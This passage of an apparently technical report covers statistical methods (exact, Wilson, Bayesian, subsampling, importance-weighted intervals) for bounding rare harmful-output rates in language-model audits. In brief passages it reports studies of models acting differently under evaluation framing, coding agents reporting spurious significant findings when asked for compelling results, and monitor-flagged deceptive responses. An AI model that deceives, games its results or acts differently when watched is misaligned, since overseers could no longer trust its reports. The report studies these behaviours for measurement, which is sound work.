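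Some statisticians prefer Wilson or Bayesian intervals because the exact interval is conservative. They argue that coverage should average close to 95% over plausible rates, and that an interval with 98% coverage at most rates is wider than it needs to be. Bowyer and colleagues take this view, and Bai and Lam recommend Wilson's interval to anyone who doesn't need guaranteed coverage. In the example, the exact interval is 10.0 events wide, the Wilson interval 9.6 and the Jeffreys interval 9.1.

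For rare events, however, Wilson's interval is narrower than the exact interval only at the lower end. Its upper limit is slightly higher than the exact one for up to about 20 events and almost equal to it after that. So when the claim is about how high the rate could be, the exact interval, though conservative, gives up almost no precision compared with Wilson's interval or the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. The Jeffreys upper limit is lower, but its coverage is less reliable.

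McGrath and Burke appear to find a much larger difference in sample size. For a margin of 40% of the rate, they calculate that the exact interval needs about 40% more outputs than the others, or about 34 expected events instead of 24 to 26. Their larger figure seems to come mostly from how they measure the margin. With 34 events, the exact and Wilson upper limits are both about 47.5, or 40% above the observed count. If the margin is half the width of the interval, the exact method needs only about 27 events.

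The Wilson interval's lower limit can be too high. If the true rate gives about 0.18 expected events, a single observed event puts the whole interval above the true rate, and coverage falls to about 84%. This error overstates the danger, so it does not undermine a claim about the upper limit.

The case for Bayesian intervals is stronger when auditors have relevant information from earlier audits or want to answer a more complicated question. For example, they can use samples from the posterior distributions for two models to estimate the probability that one has a lower event rate than the other. *Coverage-adjusted confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2012) adjusts the exact interval so that its average coverage over a chosen prior is 95%. For rates believed to be near 0 or 1, the adjusted intervals had better coverage than the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals and were shorter on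 average. However, they can have poor coverage if the true rate is far from what the auditor expected.

Auditors can also make the exact interval less conservative by sampling until they reach a planned number of events. The random quantity is then the number of outputs, which can take many more values than a small event count. In Bai and Lam's simulations of this design, the exact interval had 95.0% coverage with five events, compared with 95.7% for the normal interval and 92.5% for Wilson's. If the fifth event came at output 10,000, the exact interval would be 1.6 to 10.2 per 10,000, instead of 1.6 to 11.7 with a fixed sample of 10,000. Auditors can use the narrower interval only if they planned from the start to stop at the fifth event.

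## Clustered outputs, worst categories and weighted samples

The exact interval applies to a plain rate of independent outputs. Auditors often have other kinds of data, such as repeated responses to the same prompts, a log in time order, or outputs from a model they altered to make harmful outputs more common. Subsampling can in principle handle all of these because it requires so few assumptions.

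### The design effect

Suppose auditors write 500 prompts and generate 20 responses to each. Let ρ be the correlation between the labels of two responses to the same prompt. With m responses per prompt and n in total, the variance of the observed rate is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big].$$

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.3 it is 6.7, so the 10,000 responses carry about as much information as 1,490 independent ones.

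When events are rare, ρ is close to the probability that a second response to a prompt is harmful if the first one was. A rate of 0.05% with ρ = 0.3 could come from a model that fails 30% of the time on one prompt in 600 and never on the others. A set of 500 prompts would have a 43% chance of including none of the prompts that cause failures, in which case the audit would find no events. With 10,000 independent responses at the same rate, the chance of finding no events would be 0.7%.

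A real model's rate of harmful answers can differ this much between prompts. Angell and colleagues estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would answer one request about spreading xenophobia harmfully roughly once in eight million tries, but would do so 28% of the time for the worst of 25 rewordings.

Clustering matters only if the auditors want the rate for a larger population of prompts, which they usually do. If they want the rate for exactly these 500 prompts, fresh responses are independent, and the event count varies no more than a binomial count would.

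The effect of clustering is smaller with fewer responses per prompt. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) generated three responses to each of 400 prompts to test whether chatbots misuse stored facts about a user. If ρ were 0.3, the design effect would be 1.6, and the 1,200 responses would give as much information as 750 independent ones. Failures were common in that test, with median rates across 18 models of 53% and 97% for the two types of misuse.

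### Subsampling whole prompts

To allow for clustering, auditors can subsample prompts instead of responses. They draw b of the N prompts without replacement, keep all the responses to each, and compute the rate. The remaining steps are the same as before, with √b and √N as the scaling factors. The prompts must be independent draws from one population, but responses to the same prompt can depend on each other in any way. The sample size N is now 500 prompts rather than 10,000 responses, and the usual conditions on subsample size apply to b and N.

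Sometimes the prompts are related too. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) builds 1,249 test items by editing 157 recorded runs of AI agents, and uses resampling to estimate the uncertainty in differences between unsafe-action rates. Items from the same original run are likely to fail together, so the natural unit to resample is the run.

The next example has 67 harmful responses among the 10,000. Ten prompts produced six or seven each, and the other 490 produced none. The correlation within prompts is almost exactly 0.3, so the 67 events provide about as much information as ten independent ones.

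| Method | 95% interval for the rate |
|---|---|
| Exact, treating all responses as independent | 0.52% to 0.85% |
| Exact, for 10 events among 1,490 outputs | 0.32% to 1.23% |
| Normal, with standard errors clustered by prompt | 0.26% to 1.08% |
| Cluster bootstrap | about 0.3% to 1.1% |
| Subsampling, 25 prompts at a time | 0.19% to 0.82% |
| Betting, one bet per prompt with a stake of 0.9 | up to 1.62% |
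| Exact limit on the share of prompts that fail | up to 3.65% |

The subsampling upper limit is even lower than the one that ignores clustering. About 60% of the subsets contain none of the ten failing prompts, so the limit equals its cap of 1.22 times the observed rate. With subsets of 25 prompts, it stays at the cap until 67 of the 500 prompts (about 13%) have produced an event, however many events each produces.

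The cluster bootstrap, which draws 500 prompts with replacement, does better here because its data sets are full-sized and nearly always include some failing prompts. Its upper limit is still somewhat low, for the same reason that the ordinary bootstrap's upper limit is low with ten independent events.

The last two rows of the table have guaranteed coverage if the prompts are independent. Each prompt has a share of harmful responses between 0 and 1, so auditors can make one bet per prompt, with a stake they fix in advance. The final row uses the share of prompts that yield at least one event, which the rate cannot exceed. Its limit is high because it allows that every failing prompt might fail every time.

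If none of the 10,000 responses is harmful, the cluster bootstrap and subsampling both give an upper limit of zero. The exact limit on the share of failing prompts is 0.74%, 20 times the limit for 10,000 independent outputs. So auditors who can collect 10,000 responses will usually learn more about a rare event from 10,000 prompts with one response each.

### A cluster bootstrap with 20 prompts

In *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) tested whether models behave differently when a request says it is part of a safety evaluation. They collected 840 responses per model from only 20 requests, using two wordings, three framings and seven responses to each combination.

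Burnat and Davidson asked whether the training that turns the base model OLMo-3 into a chat model changes the effect of the evaluation framing on harmful answers. With standard errors clustered by request, the p-value was 0.025. They then drew 20 requests with replacement 1,000 times and refitted their regression each time. The bootstrap p-value was 0.18, and 26 of the refits failed.

Burnat and Davidson attribute the difference to a few resamples with hardly any harmful answers, where the estimated standard errors became unstable. The estimated effect kept its sign in 99.5% of the refits. They treat 0.025 as their main result.

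That p-value is based on very little data. The chat model's 48 harmful answers all came from eight of the 20 requests, and 29 came from a single request. A bootstrap data set leaves that request out 36% of the time. If the requests were random draws from one population, the design effect for the chat model's harmful-answer rate would be at least 18, so the 48 answers would provide only as much information as two or three independent events. The direction of the effect may well be right, but a standard error based on so few failing prompts is not reliable enough to distinguish a p-value of 0.025 from one of 0.18.

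Subsampling would make the instability worse. If each subset held five requests, about 5% of them would contain no harmful answers from the chat model, and three quarters would leave out the request that produced most of its harmful answers.

### Windows of a deployment log

Neighboring conversations in a log can be related even when there are no clear clusters. A news event may prompt many similar questions, or users may share a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards). For time-ordered data, the usual subsets are the n − b + 1 windows of b consecutive conversations, which preserve this dependence.

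Politis, Romano and Wolf (1997), in *Subsampling for heteroskedastic time series*, prove that this works even if the variability of the data changes over time. Besides the usual conditions on b, there are two main ones:

- The rescaled estimate has a limiting distribution, and the distributions for the separate windows approach it on average.
- Conversations far apart in the log are nearly independent, and the remaining dependence fades to zero as the distance grows.

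The result for an average also assumes that all observations have the same mean, so in an audit the event rate has to stay constant. It does not cover a log in which the rate doubles after a model update. It does allow the variance to follow a regular cycle, as long as the variance averages out to the same value over any long stretch.

Politis and colleagues simulated 1,000 series of 256 observations for each setting, using normal noise whose spread followed a repeating pattern. Nominal 95% intervals for the mean had the following coverage.

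| Dependence on the previous value | Ordinary bootstrap | Windows of 4 | Windows of 8 | Windows of 16 | Windows of 32 | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 90% | 96% | 95% | 93% | 91% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 93% | 93% | 91% | 90% | 94% |
| 0.8 | 47% | 74% | 82% | 85% | 85% | 92% |

The ordinary bootstrap ignores the order of the data, and with strong dependence its intervals covered the mean less than half the time. Subsampling did much better, although no window length gave adequate coverage in the last row. A bootstrap that resamples whole blocks had nearly the same coverage as subsampling in most settings.

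The last column adjusts the confidence level instead of the window length. The analyst creates artificial series by joining random blocks of the data, computes subsampling intervals from each series at many nominal levels, and picks the level at which 95% of the intervals contain the original estimate. For example, a nominal 98% interval might have 95% coverage.

This adjustment would not help with a rare event. Suppose a log of 40,000 conversations contains 20 events, all from one afternoon when a jailbreak was circulating. About 95% of windows of 2,000 conversations contain no events. The upper limit is 0.061%, and nearly any other confidence level gives the same figure. But the auditors have seen only one burst. If bursts of this size occur independently, one burst is compatible with an average of up to 5.6 bursts per log, or an event rate of 0.28%.

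### The highest rate among many categories

Auditors may also sort events into categories, such as harassment and help with weapons, and ask how high the worst category's rate could be. The highest observed rate tends to overestimate the worst category's true rate. If each of 20 categories has two expected events in 10,000 outputs, the largest of the 20 counts averages about five.

The maximum also has a kink wherever two categories have equal rates, which can break the ordinary bootstrap. Romano and Shaikh treat a better-behaved quantity, the largest standardized error among several averages. For upper limits on event rates, it is

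$$T=\max_j\frac{\sqrt n\,(p_j-S_j/n)}{\hat\sigma_j},$$

where p_j and S_j are the true rate and event count in category j, and σ̂_j is the estimated standard deviation of its labels. If c is the 95% quantile of T, all the true rates lie below S_j/n + cσ̂_j/√n at once with 95% confidence. Both subsampling and the bootstrap can estimate c with uniform validity, but only under the same condition on extreme values as for a single studentized mean. Let Z be an observation minus its mean, divided by its standard deviation. The condition for every category is

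$$\lim_{\lambda\to\infty}\ \sup_P\,E\big[Z^2\,\mathbf 1\{|Z|>\lambda\}\big]=0,$$

where the supremum is over all the distributions that the auditors want to allow for. Values many standard deviations from the mean must therefore contribute almost nothing to the variance.

As with a single rate, event labels violate this condition if rates can be arbitrarily low. For any cutoff λ, if the rate is below 1/(1+λ²), events lie beyond the cutoff and account for nearly all the variance. Dividing the events among 20 categories lowers each rate further, and any category without events has an estimated standard deviation of zero.

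The condition does hold when rates cannot fall below some fixed level. Shang and colleagues compared six changes to a scenario and found particularly high unsafe-action rates when they changed its scale or removed human oversight. Removing the chance to review an action before it took effect made 52.3% of previously safe cases unsafe. Standardized errors are not a problem at rates this high.

To put a single ceiling on the rates of rare events across all categories, auditors can compute the exact one-sided 95% upper limit for each category and report the highest. This needs no correction for the number of categories, because the reported ceiling is at least as high as the limit for the category with the highest true rate, and that limit has a 95% chance of being at or above that rate. If the category with the most events has five in 10,000 outputs, the ceiling is 0.105%.

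The auditors need a correction if they report separate limits and want all of them to hold at once. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% error equally among the 20 categories, leaving 0.25% for each. This raises the limit for five events from 0.105% to 0.152%, and the limit for no events from 0.030% to 0.060%. The correction is valid however the categories depend on each other.

Subsampling accounts for dependence between categories, so its limits could be lower than Bonferroni's if the categories overlapped a lot. For 20 independent categories with plenty of events, however, the multiplier c is 2.80, compared with 2.81 for Bonferroni. Categories that rarely apply to the same output behave almost like independent ones, so subsampling would lower their limits very little.

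### Importance-weighted rates

For very rare events, auditors can sample from an altered model that fails more often and correct for the alteration. If X_i is 1 when output i is an event and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_iX_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\text{probability of output }i\text{ under the audited model}}{\text{probability of output }i\text{ under the altered model}}.$$

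This is importance sampling. The estimate is correct on average if the altered model can produce every harmful output that the audited one can. Since the weights vary, the binomial formula no longer applies.

Angell and colleagues make a model less safe by changing its internal activations. They report matching direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and estimating probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. They judge accuracy against direct counts from 10,000 samples. This check is rough for probabilities near one in 10,000, because the direct count would contain about one event on average. They also leave out requests for which direct sampling found no events, so the comparison does not test their lowest estimates, such as five in a trillion for Phi-4.

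In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) studied how often a small model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. Their algorithm repeatedly edits a completion, accepting or rejecting each edit, which produces long chains of related completions. They computed 96% intervals by resampling whole chains, a form of cluster bootstrap, and used Wilson intervals for direct sampling.

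When Dorman and colleagues compared estimates from half-length and full-length chains, some estimates for the rarest texts differed by nearly as much as the estimates themselves. The difference was often about half the width of the confidence interval. Resampling chains cannot correct an error they all share from being too short.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) also compare estimates with direct counts in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. The failures are pieces of insecure code. They take a model before and after safety training, measure how the training changed the probability of each next word fragment, and reverse the change until failures are common. They make two estimates from one labeled batch of 1,024 outputs. One uses importance weights. The other measures how fast the logarithm of the failure rate rises with the strength of the reversal,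 and extrapolates in a straight line back to the audited model.

Of 41 straight-line estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the direct count, for rates as low as a few in 100,000. Measuring such rates directly can take hundreds of thousands of labeled outputs. The straight-line method also needs a scan of unlabeled outputs, which accounted for most of the sampling.

The intervals were less successful than the estimates. The next table shows three of the harder cases, with 95% bootstrap intervals in parentheses. A ratio of 1 means the estimate matches the direct count, and the CWE numbers identify types of security weakness.

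| Task and stage of training | Direct rate | Weighted estimate ÷ direct rate | Straight-line estimate ÷ direct rate | Direct failures whose code also appeared in the batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-329, later | 0.012% | 0.013 (0.008 to 0.020) | 1.31 (0.75 to 2.31) | 0% |
| CWE-502, later | 0.008% | 0.041 (0.021 to 0.091) | 0.12 (0.06 to 0.26) | 12% |
| CWE-329, earlier | 0.39% | 1.32 (0.85 to 2.11) | 5.03 (3.22 to 8.20) | 90% |

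In the first row, the weighted estimate is too low by a factor of 77, and its interval is far from the direct count. Reichherzer and colleagues explain that the bootstrap cannot account for forms of failure that are absent from the batch. Across the 12 longer coding targets, two intervals for the weighted estimate and five for the straight-line estimate exclude a ratio of 1. Correct 95% intervals would exclude it for fewer than one of the 12 targets on average.

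### Uneven weights

A weighted estimate can look precise and be very wrong. Suppose a model produces failure A with a probability of one in a million and failure B with a probability of one in 10,000. The altered model produces A in 20% of its outputs but B in only one in 100,000.

In a batch of 1,000 outputs, the auditors will see about 200 cases of A, each with a weight of 0.000005. They have a 99% chance of seeing no B, in which case their estimate is one in a million, about 100 times too low, with an apparent margin of error of 12% of the estimate. In the other 1% of audits, a single B with a weight of 10 raises the estimate to 1%, about 100 times too high. The estimate is correct on average over many audits.

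This problem is most extreme when the weighted average has infinite variance, as happens when the chance of a value above x falls in proportion to 1/x^a, with a between 1 and 2. The error of the average then shrinks in proportion to n^(−(1−1/a)), more slowly than the usual n^(−1/2), and its limiting distribution is not normal. The ordinary bootstrap fails, much as it does for a sample maximum, because the result depends on a few of the largest values.

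Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf showed in 1999 that subsampling remains valid for such averages. Small subsets rarely contain the largest values, so they reproduce the errors of a fresh small sample. The analyst must estimate the rate of convergence or studentize the average so that the rate cancels. For a = 1.5, errors shrink in proportion to n^(−1/3), so an interval that assumes the usual √n rate would be too narrow.

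This is the strongest theoretical argument for subsampling in importance-weighted audits, but it depends on the batch containing enough large weights to show how they are distributed. In the made-up case, 99% of batches contain only form A. Every subset of such a batch does too, so subsampling gives another narrow interval around one in a million.

Auditors can limit the weights by drawing some outputs from the unaltered model. If 10% of the outputs come from it and the auditors compute each weight from the combined source, no weight can exceed 10. They can then divide the weighted labels by 10 to get values between 0 and 1, and use a betting interval with guaranteed coverage. With 10,000 outputs in total, though, the interval's upper limit cannot fall below about 0.37%, the same limit they would get from 1,000 direct outputs with no events. To claim a lower limit, they have to assume that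 the altered model produces all the important forms of failure.

Angell and colleagues instead mix the two models at each token (a word or part of one). With equal shares, each token can double the weight, so the maximum after ten tokens is 1,024. They can stop this growth by switching back to the audited model after a chosen number of tokens.

### Subsamples and AI-chosen analyses

Researchers have used subsampling for a different purpose in work with AI agents that analyze data. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four agents simulated data with no real effects and asked them for a compelling finding. The agents reported statistically significant results 54% to 98% of the time.

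To correct the p-value, the researchers run the agent again on many subsamples and record how often it chooses the same analysis. They also run the chosen analysis on each subsample to see whether the result looks favorable. If a p-value is valid for an analysis fixed in advance, then by Bayes' rule

$$P(\text{p-value}\le t\mid\text{chosen})=t\times\frac{P(\text{chosen}\mid\text{p-value}\le t)}{P(\text{chosen})}.$$

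The fraction is the factor by which a favorable result raises the chance that the agent chooses the analysis. If it is 2, a reported p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.06. Gunsilius and colleagues found that the correction brought the rate of false findings close to the nominal 5% in simulations. The correction requires the agent's choices to settle into a stable pattern as the data set grows.

An audit could use the same correction if an agent chose which harm category or group of prompts to test. Subsampling suits this problem because no formula describes how an agent chooses. However, the correction produces a corrected p-value rather than a confidence interval for a harm rate.

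### What published audits report

No published AI audit appears to report a subsampling interval for a harm rate. The evaluations in this section use clustered standard errors, bootstraps or comparisons with direct counts, and developers often publish only the observed rate.

Reichherzer and colleagues give examples of such results. OpenAI's o1 system card reports that a monitor flagged 0.17% of responses to 100,000 synthetic prompts as deceptive. Another study found no deliberate misgrading by a model in 2,800 runs. If those runs were independent, the exact 95% upper limit on the misgrading rate would be 0.13%, but subsampling would give an upper limit of zero.

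The o1 result has enough events for subsampling to work. A rate of 0.17% means about 170 flagged responses, and subsets of 5,000 would contain 8.5 on average. If the responses were independent, the subsampling upper limit would be 0.195%, compared with 0.198% for the exact interval.
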